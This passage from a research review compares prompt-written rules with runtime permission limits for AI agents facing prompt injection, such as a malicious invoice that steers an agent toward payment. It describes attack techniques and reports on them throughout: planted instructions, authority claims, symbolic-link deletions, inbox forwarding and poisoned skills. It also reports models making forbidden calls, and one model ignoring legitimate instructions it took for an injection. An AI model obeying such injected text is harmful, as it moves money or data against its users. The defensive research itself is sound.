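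FairyClaw also chooses skills for new sub-sessions by scoring each candidate against the delegated task. The code does the scoring, but the parent agent's planner can word the task. A parent that had read the invoice could word the task so that the payment skill is the best match.

The third option is to have a model that hasn't seen the untrusted data choose the skill. It reads the clerk's request and the list of skills, but not the invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a basic form of this, in which a model commits to the tools it will need for a task and the controller disables all others. This option requires no extra work from the user and handles requests that a table doesn't cover.

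However, it is hard to ensure that this model hasn't seen untrusted data. The clerk may paste part of the invoice into the request, and the model would still read the skill descriptions, which could mislead it as they did in the coordinator attack.

The clean model also can't respond to what is in the invoice. A developer could let the working agent advise it, but *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) explains why this is risky even if the agent never mistakes data for a command. An agent has to read data to make decisions, so the data can sway its judgement. For example, a final notice threatening to cut off the office's electricity today contains no instruction to the agent, but it could still persuade a model that paying is the sensible next step.

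*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes a more exact division, which sets out which source may decide each part of a permission instead of marking a source as trusted or untrusted overall. In its example, a user wants tables extracted from two PDFs and one issue opened in a named GitHub repository. The runtime should track which source may choose the tool, which may fill in the repository and which may set how far the user's approval extends. In the accounts office, the invoice could supply the amount and the company's own records could supply the account number, but only the clerk could decide to start paying.

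## Experiments comparing prompt rules with runtime limits

In most tests, models exceeded a limit much less often when the prompt stated it, but written rules rarely stopped them completely under attack. Runtime limits stopped nearly all of the forbidden actions they covered, although the design of several of these experiments guaranteed that result whatever the model did. None of the experiments used planted text to make an agent load a second skill, so none matches the invoice case exactly.

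### How much a written rule helps

In the most direct test of restricting agents by prompt alone, three models chose from 507 tools in 200 tasks designed to draw them outside their permitted area. For example, an agent restricted to customer records might be asked to update a client's record and also charge the client's card. When the prompt didn't list the permitted tools, the models chose an unauthorised tool in 48% to 68% of tasks, depending on the model. Claims of authority, such as a user posing as the chief financial officer, were the most effective at causing this, with rates as high as 96%.

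A system prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others lowered the overall rate to between 4% and 37%. More capable models did not reliably follow this prompt better. When a proxy removed the unauthorised tools before the tool list reached the model, the rate was 0%, because the model had no forbidden tools to choose.

These rates probably overstate the danger to the accounts office. The models had to call a tool on every task, so they couldn't decline. Most of the attacks also came from the user, whereas the office's clerk is honest and the attack is in the invoice. A model may be less likely to follow instructions in an invoice than instructions from its user.

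A newer model showed a similar pattern. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with policies on how it could use permitted tools, such as a maximum transfer amount. When the prompt left out the policy, the agent violated it in 98.5% of attack episodes. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was 14.8%, and the agent refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. The 98.5% figure is high by design, because the researchers built the attack cases from calls that an agent unaware of the policy had already made.

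They also trained a separate model to check each call against the policy. This guard let violations through in 8.2% of attack episodes and blocked at least one call in 7.5% of legitimate episodes. Moving the decision out of the agent helped, but the guard could still misjudge a call because it was also a language model. Code that compares the transfer amount with the limit doesn't have this weakness.

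A written rule can even increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that help respond to cyberattacks, with 200 runs for each combination of model and prompt. Adding the policy to the prompt made GPT-5.2 violate it slightly less often but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 violate it much more often. All the violations involved actions that required approval. Deterministic enforcement reduced the risk without reducing how much of the task the models covered.

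The best result for written rules comes from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Once the researchers added a statement of what each task authorised, no coding agent proposed a command outside that scope. However, every request was benign, and no injected text conflicted with the statement. The researchers had also derived the statements from the reference answers, so nothing was missing from them. A clear rule may well be enough when the agent would otherwise misjudge what the user wanted, but it is harder to rely on when an attacker gives the agent a reason to break it.

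### An urgent request to delete some users

Stettler and colleagues, who sell Skilder, compared three ways of giving an agent its tools. The first gave one agent every tool in a flat list. The second used a coordinator that delegated to specialist agents, each with its own tools and instructions. The third used Skilder's roles, which the agent learns from a catalogue as needed. They ran 13 scenarios on six models, with ten trials per model in most scenarios and five in the rest. The tools returned made-up data, and a simulated authorisation layer stood in for the product, so the results are evidence about the design, not the software that customers run.

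In one scenario, a user gets ordinary support and then claims that a manager has verbally approved deleting some test users. With the flat list, a destructive call executed in 23 of 60 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 each behaved safely in all ten trials, GPT-5.5 in four, Gemma 4 in one and Ministral 3 in none.

With the full set of specialists, the coordinator delegated to the administration specialist in 30 of 60 trials, but a destructive call ran in only 3. The specialists' own instructions probably explain much of this improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt rule, because each specialist also started with a fresh context and the setup made more model calls. The flat-list agent had no explicit rule, only hints in the tool descriptions.

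Two designs made the deletion impossible. One removed the administration specialist from the coordinator's roster, and the other excluded the administration role from the SKILDER session. Both isolated the role in all 60 trials, so this protection doesn't require SKILDER. A developer using specialist agents can get the same protection by deciding in advance which specialists a given user may reach.

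Another scenario more closely resembled a refused skill switch. A security investigator asked for a fraud check, an email to the customer under suspicion and a full export of that customer's personal data. The email and export tools belonged to a billing role outside the session's authorisation scope. Qwen 3.5 tried to learn that role, and the catalogue denied the request. With the flat list, only 12 of 60 trials passed, 10 of them on Opus 4.7. However, the out-of-scope requests came from the user, not from text that the agent had retrieved.

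### Refunds in the wrong order

The SKILDER study's clearest comparison of a written rule with a runtime limit concerns a refund after a service outage. Company policy requires the agent to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a service credit. The agent may refund up to $500 only after the customer has declined both offers. All the agents received the same policy as the result of a tool call. In two of the five conditions, a software guard also blocked any refund attempted before the agent had opened the ticket and made both offers.

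Each condition had 30 trials, five on each of the six models.

| Condition | Trials with a premature refund | Trials with a blocked attempt | Trials completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list, policy only | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Specialist agents, policy only | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| SKILDER, policy only | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Flat list with guard | 0 | 8 | 27 |
| SKILDER with guard | 0 | 12 | 24 |

The two flat-list rows differ only in the guard. With the policy text alone, premature refunds occurred in 9 trials, and adding the guard prevented all of them. The guard worked equally well on a flat list and in SKILDER. Stettler and colleagues accept that the benefit comes from enforcement outside the model rather than from their product's roles.

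Blocking an action didn't always lead to a correct result. After a blocked attempt, the agent went on to complete a valid refund in 6 of 8 trials on the flat list and 8 of 12 in SKILDER. In the remaining trials, the company kept its money, but the customer didn't get a refund that the policy allowed. In the accounts office, a similar failure would be an agent that tries to pay, is refused and never writes the summary.

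Without a guard, such mistakes can also go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined agents whose tools accept any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. In 78% of the failures with a low-cost model, the tool returned no error and the records were left wrong. Checks in code prevented a known class of these mistakes, but added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions. A payment tool that already refuses unknown account numbers might therefore gain less from another check than one that accepts any number.

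In SKILDER, agents attempted a premature refund in 12 of the 30 guarded trials and 5 of the 30 unguarded ones. The guard can't have caused the extra attempts, because an agent encounters it only after attempting a premature refund. The difference must come mostly from ordinary variation between runs, so comparisons based on 30 trials can be off by quite a lot.

### Learning a second role

A limit on roles would be a nuisance if it blocked legitimate role changes, so Stettler and colleagues tested two. In one, a customer reports a duplicate charge, the support operator then notices signs of fraud, and the agent has to learn the fraud role partway through the conversation. SKILDER agents passed 53 of 60 trials, compared with 55 for the flat list and 53 for the specialist agents.

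In the other scenario, a single message asks for a cheaper plan and a repair to a broken feature, which need two different roles. Nothing later in the conversation prompts the agent to learn the second role. SKILDER agents passed 38 of 60 trials, the flat-list agents 35 and the specialist agents 30. Results varied widely between models. Gemma 4 passed all ten trials with SKILDER and none with the flat list, while GPT-5.5 passed seven with SKILDER and all ten with the flat list. Qwen 3.5 passed none with SKILDER because it never learned both roles.

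These results show that capable models can work with roles they load themselves. The results aren't evidence for single-skill activation, because learned roles accumulate. Hostile text in an account record that the agent reads during the fraud check could therefore still trigger a billing action.

In 3 of 10 trials of a simple refund request, Opus 4.7 mistook the support role's legitimate instructions for a prompt injection, ignored part of them and told the customer so. The instructions required the agent to offer alternatives before a refund, and they reached the model as a tool result, as an attacker's text would. A model that becomes more suspicious of injected text may therefore also follow legitimate skills less reliably, at least when the runtime delivers both in the same way.

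### The same request under different permissions

The variation between SKILDER runs illustrates a general difficulty. If an agent tries to delete a file in one trial and merely reads it in the next, the second trial will look safer whatever permissions it used. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoids this by holding the model's request fixed. The method, called paired replay, works as follows:

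1. The model gets a user's task and makes a call to fetch some content, such as reading a file.
2. The content comes back with an attacker's text in it, and the model makes one more decision.
3. The test system freezes any tool request that results, restores the files and accounts to their earlier state, and submits the identical request under each of four sets of credentials.
4. If the credentials don't permit the request, the model sees the refusal and gets one further decision.

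One set of credentials didn't restrict actions or resources. The other three enforced the same scope, allowing only the actions and resources that the researcher had approved for the task. They differed in other security features, such as proof of who was sending the request.

The method also separates two events that a single attack success rate would combine. Let $q$ be the model's request, $I_t$ the set of requests that task $t$ authorises, and $p$ the credentials in use. Hagverdiyev counts the model as compromised when

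$$q \notin I_t,$$

and counts a harmful execution only when this is true and the request also succeeds under $p$. Changing the credentials can change the second count but not the first. Suppose the invoice persuades an agent to request a payment and the runtime refuses. The model has been compromised and no money has moved. A test that recorded only the lost money would count this as a success for the defence but couldn't distinguish it from a case in which the model ignored the invoice.

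Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and ran each attacked scenario ten times on five small models. The table covers the 6,374 valid decisions the models made after reading the attacker's text.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests | Executed with broad credentials | Executed with scoped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
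| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

About a fifth of the out-of-scope requests, 405 in all, failed even with broad credentials. One was for a calendar that didn't exist. Replay shows that these requests would have failed without the scoped credentials, whereas under fresh sampling some of the failures could easily be credited to them.

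The scoped credentials never blocked a request that the task permitted. After a request was blocked, the models usually did something harmless. With the simplest scoped credentials, they made an authorised call or stopped using tools in 1,766 of 2,054 cases, though Mistral 7B did so in only 83 of 154. No second attempt caused harm. But Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the models finished their tasks, so an agent that gave up after a blocked request could count as having continued safely.

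The published examples also provide some evidence about written rules, although the experiment wasn't designed to test them. In one, the user asks for a summary of a report and adds that the agent must not modify any file. The report contains an instruction to delete it, and Gemma 3 requests the deletion despite the user's rule. Hagverdiyev didn't run the same tasks without such rules, so the results can't show how many other violations the rules prevented.

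A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection. By the benchmark's scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 injected runs with broad credentials and in none of 24 with scoped credentials. The model completed its assigned task in only 5 of the runs with broad credentials and 6 of those with scoped credentials, and some runs ended before it had read the injected text. The result agrees with the main experiment but adds little evidence.

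Hagverdiyev also tested two stronger models hosted by their makers, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Neither made an out-of-scope request in any of its valid decisions under attack, 253 for Luna and 234 for Muse. This supports relying on the model, but the attacks were short, fixed instructions that no one had tuned against either model. Even if every decision were independent, the true rate for each model could still be slightly over 1%. The runs also didn't test whether the credentials would block an out-of-scope request, because neither model made one.

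*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) used replay to compare several kinds of enforcement on the same 1,134 recorded runs. For one deterministic checker, examining the finished record gave the same decision on all 2,975 tool calls as simulating a check before each call ran. But a recorded run can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so Hagverdiyev let the models continue after each refusal.

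Replay can compare runtime limits with each other but not with written rules, because runtime limits act after the model has made its request, while a written rule affects which request it makes. To measure a rule's effect, researchers have to run the model again with the rule in its prompt and accept the variation between runs.

### Injected text and agents with separate permissions

Hagverdiyev's agents made only a few decisions per task. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested a longer workflow in which a coordinating agent repairs faulty Python code with help from subagents. The attacker's text was in one of five places: a project's introductory document, its instructions for agents, a skill file, a comment in the code or the output of a command.

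Their example shows why a single limit for the whole task can allow too much. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker plants a message in the test output, telling the agent that a security key has changed and should be replaced in a source file. The repair requires permission to edit source files, so a single policy for the task would have to allow this change too. If only the editing subagent has that permission, the subagent that runs the tests can't replace the key even if it tries to follow the message.

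In CapScope, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. The runtime limits the whole task to those files and commands and gives each agent access to only some of them. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 trials with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three other arrangements, which gave agents either all the user's permissions or one shared policy. CapScope agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 for the others.

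This experiment matches the invoice example better than the others do in two ways. The attack text came from material that the agent read during its work, and each agent's permissions depended on its part of the task. The comparison suggests that enforcement in code isn't enough if the permissions are too broad.

CapScope doesn't prevent in-scope misuse, and an allowed command can run other code from the project, so Bouras and colleagues recommend a sandbox as well.

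### Reading a zero that the design guarantees

The proof in the previous section shows that a complete check on tool calls stops every forbidden call, so testing more models would add nothing to it. A trial can only reveal an error in the checking code, and only if the model attempts a forbidden call.

By this standard, the zeros are not equally informative. Hagverdiyev's scoped credentials faced 2,054 forbidden requests and refused them all, which is a real test of that code. In another SKILDER scenario, a user demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent with a limit of $500. Stettler and colleagues report that the limit held in all 60 trials, but the agent tried to exceed it only once. The other 59 trials didn't test the limit at all. (In nine of them, the agent paid a smaller refund that the customer hadn't asked for, a misuse that the limit permits.)

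Such tests are still worth running, because several of the approval controls described earlier failed in practice when the code didn't load a rule or didn't cover every route. Nobody would have found these faults from the proof. But a researcher can test the code more easily by sending it forbidden requests directly, without waiting for a prompt injection to make a model send them.

The experiments also measure how often models would cause harm without a runtime limit, how much a written rule changes this, and what models do after a refusal. The results vary widely. Hagverdiyev's two hosted models never made an out-of-scope request, while in about one attack episode in seven, Claude Sonnet 5 broke a policy it could read. These results are compatible because the attackers had different advantages. In the tests on Sonnet 5, the attacker wrote the user's request, and the violation could be as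 subtle as a transfer slightly over the allowed amount. In Hagverdiyev's tests, the user was honest and the hosted models only had to ignore an obvious instruction in a document.

These results suggest that a written rule reduces violations but doesn't reliably prevent them, and that a limit in code can prevent the actions it covers. It is still unknown how often a current model would switch skills because of an invoice, with or without a written rule. In the SKILDER scenarios and the test with 507 tools, the pressure came mainly from the user. Hagverdiyev used planted text but no skills, and Bouras and colleagues compared permission systems rather than comparing a written rule with an enforced one.

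### An experiment that would test an injected skill switch

The direct test outlined earlier starts with invoice-summary active, the payment skill installed and the attacker's text only in the invoice. To compare a written rule with runtime limits, researchers would need at least five conditions:

| Condition | Rule in the prompt | Payment skill can load | Payment tool can run |
|---|---|---|---|
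| No limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Written rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill blocked | No | No | Yes |
| Tool blocked | No | Yes | No |
| Both blocked | No | No | No |

The last three conditions are tested separately because an agent can make a payment without loading the payment skill. If blocking only the skill barely reduced the number of payments, single-skill activation would also need to withdraw tools to be of much use. A large reduction would mean that the skill's instructions contribute to the attack.

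Each condition would also need runs with an ordinary invoice and runs with an invoice that contains harmless extra text. Agents sometimes load skills they don't need, so if an agent loads the payment skill after reading a hostile invoice, the attack may not be the cause. Tasks in which the clerk does ask for a payment would also show whether the written rule makes the agent refuse legitimate work.

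The researchers would have to record several events separately. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, distinguishes whether an agent can see a skill, whether a search ranks the skill highly, whether the agent loads it, whether the agent follows it, and what happens as a result. In the invoice test, the important events would be a request for the payment skill, the loading of its text, a request for the payment tool and an executed payment. Recording any false account number in the summary would also be useful, since none of the five conditions would prevent that.

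Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have published a plan, *Skill Roulette*, that could serve as a starting point. They intend to record which skills agents load in 20,400 trials, and whether a skill loads alone or with others, using Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents, each with the same two models. The plan includes no attacks, but it puts an instruction not to use skills in five different places, from a comment in a file to the system prompt. A prompt-only scope depends on models giving a rule more weight when it comes from the developer, and the results should show whether they do.

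#### The effect of loading the skill

If agents that loaded the payment skill paid the attacker more often than agents that didn't, loading the skill might not be the cause. An agent that had already decided to pay would be more likely to load the skill, and might have paid without it.

Zhang uses a hypothetical skill that has no effect to show how misleading such comparisons can be. Every run succeeds with probability one half, and the agent happens to load the skill in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs have a success rate of 100%, while independent runs of the same tasks without the skill have a rate of 50%, so the skill appears to add 50 percentage points. Pairing the runs by task doesn't remove the error.

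A better method is to save the agent's state when it requests the payment skill. Researchers would then run the agent twice from that state, once with the skill loaded and once with the request refused, leaving the payment tool available in both runs. Repeating this from many saved states would measure the effect of loading the skill itself. Zhang notes that this method works only if researchers can restore the full state, including the environment, and specify how the agent continues.

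The answer probably differs between runtimes, so a result from one product would be weak evidence about the others. In the replay test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, 1 of 12 attacks worked again as an ordinary message in Kimi Code CLI, compared with 4 of 8 in Qwen Code.

#### Strong enough attacks and enough runs

The attacks would have to get agents to request the payment skill at least some of the time. Otherwise the runtime would have nothing to refuse, as in Hagverdiyev's test of hosted models. The researchers should also tune the attacks separately against each condition. An invoice written for an agent with no rule might fail against the written rule only because whoever wrote it didn't know about the rule. A real attacker could add a sentence claiming that the clerk had granted an exception.

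Researchers could replay each out-of-scope request under all the runtime limits, as Hagverdiyev did, but testing the written rule would require new runs. Distinguishing a switch rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 430 independent runs per condition, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The closest existing attack experiment used 12 runs per pair of skills and model.

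Rare events need even more. If an agent never switches skills in $n$ independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below $p$ only when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Lee and colleagues use the same calculation to decide how many times in a row an agent must load the right skill before they trust a task. For a miss rate of 5%, the number is 59, which they round up to 60. For 1% it is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. An accounts office that handles a thousand outside invoices a year would want at least 2,995 runs without a miss before relying on a written rule alone, and even then the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

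## Trials of permissions finer than the skill

Even when a runtime keeps an agent in the right skill, with only the tools that skill needs, the agent can still do harm with those tools. Researchers have therefore tested permissions that also specify details such as which account a payment goes to or how many payments the agent may make. These permissions stop many attacks that a list of allowed tools lets through. They do little when the attacker wrote the source the permission relies on, or when the harm is in the wording of a document the agent is supposed to write.

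### Attacks that need no new tool

Some attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, as when the clerk asks for a summary and the invoice induces a payment. Others use a tool that the task already needs, as when the clerk asks the agent to pay a bill and planted text changes only the account number. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) counted both kinds in AgentDojo by pairing its ordinary tasks with its attacks and comparing the tool calls that each required. In 524 pairs, which the paper calls cross-tool, the attack needed at least one extra tool. In 85 within-tool pairs, it needed only the task's own tools, with a different recipient, file or other sensitive argument. Another 20 pairs had no comparable tool call.

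Within-tool attacks are therefore 14% of the pairs they could classify. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the accounts office, they are 42 of 144, or 29%. (These shares depend on which attacks the benchmark's designers chose to write, so they aren't estimates of what real attackers do.)

One existing defence asks a model to choose the tools relevant to the user's request and hides the rest from the agent. In tests on four models, this filter greatly reduced cross-tool attacks but left the agents noticeably more exposed to within-tool ones.

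*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) shows the same gap more starkly in a test with file deletion. A monitor between the agents and a deletion tool compared each deletion with a token that covered a limited set of files. No file was lost in 83 attempts to delete something outside the token's scope. Thirty-four of those attempts used symbolic links, shortcuts that appear to be inside a permitted folder but lead elsewhere. A monitor that checked only the text of the path would have let them through. In 31 of 42 other trials, a deputy with a valid token was induced to delete something inside the token's scope. The monitor allowed these deletions because the token covered those files.

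Leong describes the first result as a test that the code is correct, not an estimate of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one flaw in its code, which Leong then fixed. The paper corrects an earlier version that Leong says nobody should cite for its headline results. No code or data accompany the paper, so other researchers can't yet rerun the trials.

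### Fixing the recipient as well as the tool

ToolFence, the system that Li, Cao and Xiao built, tries to close this gap by checking arguments. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the user's request into a set of permissions. This model sees only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools.
2. Each permission names a tool, a number of uses and a rule for each argument. The rule may require a value from the user's request or from a trusted record, or a value from a particular tool's output. It may also leave the argument free.
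3. When the agent requests a call, ordinary code compares it with the permissions.
4. If the task seems to need a tool that no permission covers, another model decides whether the user's request justifies adding one.

In step 3, a call runs only if

$$\text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa > 0).$$

The first condition is that the task has reached the right stage, the second that the tool and its effect match the permission, and the third that every argument obeys its rule. The number of uses remaining is $\kappa$. Suppose the user authorises one payment of \$100 to BillPay, and planted text gets the agent to request \$100 for Mallory. The tool and the amount are right, but BindOK fails because the payee is wrong. A second payment to BillPay would also fail, because $\kappa$ would be 0.

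Li and colleagues tested how much each condition contributes. They collected tool requests from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and on 40 cases from a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's stored memory. They added requests of their own and checked the whole set against four versions of the permissions.

| What the permission fixes | Unauthorised requests admitted, AgentDojo banking | Unauthorised requests admitted, Agent Security Bench |
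|---|---|---|
| The tool | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0% |

All four versions allowed every legitimate request. The strictest version also had little effect on ordinary work. Task completion fell from 41.67% to 39.58% on the banking tasks and stayed at 39.21% on the other benchmark.

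The 89% probably overstates how poorly a plain tool list performs. The added requests included two new kinds of violation that a tool list can't stop: using a permission at the wrong stage, and using it again after it had run out. Of the 285 unauthorised requests, the stage check stopped 113 and the limit on uses stopped another 113. The counts match, so these were probably the added requests. Without them, 59 requests would remain. A permission that fixes only the tool would admit 28 of those, and one that also fixes the source of the arguments would admit 5. On this reading, the source rule stops 23 of the 28 requests that a tool list would admit, although it seems to contribute least in the table.

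A second experiment supports this. On Llama 3.3 70B, with attacks from Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate was 45.4% with no defence and 5.1% with all of ToolFence. When the researchers removed only the argument checks, the rate rose to 24.0%.

The five requests that got past the strictest version all came from one task, in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, no check on its origin could catch it.

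The malicious invoice is a harder case than ToolFence's own payment example. In that example, the user names a bill to pay and the false account number arrives in a different message, so the source rule catches it. In the accounts office, the attacker wrote the invoice itself, so if the clerk asks the agent to pay it and the permission takes the recipient from the invoice, the attacker's account number passes every check. To prevent this, the permission would have to take the recipient from another source, such as the company's own list of suppliers, which ToolFence's rules allow. The rules help less when the clerk only wants a summary, because the false account number comes from the invoice, which is where the note is supposed to get it.

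ToolFence's results also depend heavily on the type of attack. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded on any of the four models tested, but these attacks followed six fixed templates that nobody had tuned against ToolFence. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of longer attacks, 20.1% to 38.3% succeeded, compared with 76.3% to 82.1% without a defence. Those attacks spread false information over several records, such as emails, calendar entries and search results, until the harmful action looks like a necessary step in the task. Li and colleagues report that the model in step 4 may then approve a permission that is too broad. Removing that model would prevent such approvals, but in the Llama experiment it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence.

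### SkillGuard's list of permissions for each skill

ToolFence writes new permissions for each request. SkillGuard, whose handling of newly loaded skills came up earlier, attaches them to the skill:

1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of action it needs, such as reading files or posting data to the web. An entry can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's confirmation. It can also set limits, such as a folder that the skill must stay inside.
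2. When the skill loads, these entries join the session's permissions, and a hook checks each tool call against them.
3. SkillGuard refers doubtful actions to the user, including any that exceed a limit. The user may allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it.
4. If the call is a shell command, a small agent reads the command and any script it would run, then infers what kinds of action they involve. SkillGuard checks those too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

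The last step is meant to solve the shell problem without removing shell access. In one test, a poisoned skill for editing Word documents contained an instruction to run a backup script. A model analyzed the script and predicted that it would post data to the web. The manifest didn't list that action, so SkillGuard blocked the script. This protection is weaker than a sandbox, which would stop the upload regardless of what the model predicted.

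The *SkillGuard* trial used 50 cases from SKILL-INJECT, whose attacks are in the skills' own files. Each case had a contextual version, which presented the harmful instruction as a plausible part of the work, and an obvious version, which inserted it bluntly. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 50.

| Agent and model | Contextual, unguarded | Contextual, guarded | Obvious, unguarded | Obvious, guarded |
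|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini Flash 2.5 | 39 | 27 | 28 | 18 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 3 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall rate | 35.3% | 20.7% | 36.7% | 18.0% |

Claude Code had little room to improve. It refused or questioned suspicious instructions more often than the other agents. But it also finished fewer of its legitimate tasks, so some of the attacks on it probably failed because it couldn't carry them out.

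The researchers automatically approved every action that a manifest declared. They call the result a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, because a real user might deny some of those actions. That seems right for this test, but the manifests themselves helped SkillGuard. Two of the researchers wrote them by hand from the clean version of each skill, so the attacker had no influence over them. A malicious publisher who wrote the manifest could declare web access.

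Two types of attack got through. In one, a poisoned email skill told the agent to forward the whole inbox to another address "for monitoring". The skill's manifest allowed it to send email, and SkillGuard couldn't distinguish the forwarding from a message the user wanted to send. In the other, the agent was told to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

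The paper suggests limiting web access to named domains. This would stop a document skill from uploading files to an unknown server, but not the forwarding attack, because the email service has the same domain whoever the recipient is. A rule on the recipient, as in ToolFence, might stop that attack. Neither rule would help with the altered document, because the harm there is entirely in the text.

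### SkillScope's fit between the skill and the request

Some skills do more than the user asked even when nobody has attacked them. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks periods of focused work. A user might ask it only for a graph of the past week, but the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, along with details of the computer and its command history. Sending a report might be fine if the user had asked for that, so a fixed list of permissions for the skill can't determine whether the agent should send one.

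SkillScope treats an action $a$ as over-privileged for a request $p$ when

$$\neg\,\text{Auth}_p(a) \ \vee\ \text{Unnec}(a,p),$$

that is, when the request doesn't authorise the action or when the agent could do the job without it. It looks for such actions before anyone uses the skill:

1. It builds a graph of the skill's actions from both SKILL.md and the scripts, with links that show which action leads to which.
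2. A model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and picks out the suspicious ones.
3. For each suspicious action, a model writes user requests that would lead the agent to it. The agent carries out each request twice, once with the action and once without.
4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.
5. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the agent reaches an over-privileged action only under a stated condition, such as that the user has asked to send the report. It may also split a script, so that the agent can run the harmless part alone.

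In a test on 95 over-privileged skills, the rewriting reduced instances of over-privileged actions during tasks from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%. SkillScope had detected those 472 instances, while human annotators had identified 507. If the rewriting does not affect the 35 that SkillScope missed, the reduction is about 82%. The rewritten skills also worked in four commercial products: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae. Of 279 over-privileged actions, 27 to 38 remained, depending on the product.

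The conditions disrupt legitimate work much less than deleting the over-privileged actions does. Agents completed all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills, but could complete only 144 with those actions deleted.

But these results provide little evidence of how well SkillScope resists injected text. SkillScope writes its conditions into SKILL.md, and the agent's own model decides whether they hold. Apart from the split scripts, this is a prompt-only scope, and as with other such scopes, the agent can fail to follow it. Wu and colleagues found that in some skills the agent missed the condition because the surrounding instructions diluted it, even without an attack. A malicious invoice could falsely state that the clerk has already asked for the payment, and the model that reads this would also judge whether the condition holds.

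### Why a tool filter can report zero

SkillGuard let through about a fifth of the attacks in its trial, whereas the proxy in the earlier test with 507 tools let through none. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't show that the proxy is the better defence.

Let $w$ be the share of attacks that need only permitted tools, and $s$ the rate at which those attacks succeed. A perfect tool filter stops every other attack and has no effect on these, so the overall success rate is

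$$w \times s.$$

In the test with 507 tools, only the choice of an unauthorised tool counted as a failure, so $w$ was 0 and the result had to be 0 too. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, $w$ is 29%, so if half of the within-tool attacks worked, 14.5% of all attacks would succeed even with a perfect filter. A benchmark's designers can therefore make a tool filter look perfect or useless by choosing which attacks to include.

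The same problem affects limits on amounts, as the smaller, unrequested refunds in the SKILDER trials showed.

Comparing defences fairly requires running them on the same attacks, as Li and colleagues did for ToolFence and the filter in which a model chooses the relevant tools. The results below are for agents using Alibaba's Qwen3-max.

| | No defence | Tool filter | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
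| Attack success, AgentDojo | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Attack success, Agent Security Bench | 40.2% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, AgentLAB | 76.3% | 40.4% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 66.3% | 48.3% | 64.3% |

On AgentDojo, the filter stopped nearly as many attacks as ToolFence. Its main drawback there was that it hurt performance on ordinary tasks, probably because a model that must choose tools in advance sometimes omits one the task needs. ToolFence can add a missing permission during the task.

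### Permission that outlives what the user approved

A permission that was right when the user granted it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, give an example similar to that of the accounts office. A user authorises one payment to a supplier through a skill called invoice-pay, which relies on version 2.1 of a bank-transfer skill. Before the payment goes out, the bank-transfer skill updates to version 2.2, which changes the recipient. The folder and digital signature of invoice-pay do not change. A runtime that identifies skills by name would still show one active skill, the one the user approved.

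Their design, ClosureBound, ties the permission to everything that the payment depends on. When the user grants it, the runtime traces the skill's instructions, files, helper skills, software packages, tools, models and outside services. It computes a single fingerprint, $\rho_0$, from all of these and the links between them. Immediately before the payment, it traces them again to get $\rho_t$. The payment can go ahead only if

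$$\rho_t = \rho_0 \quad \text{and} \quad e \in A,$$

where $e$ is the payment's actual effect and $A$ is the set of effects that the permission allows. The full design also checks that the permission is still valid and that nothing has used it already.

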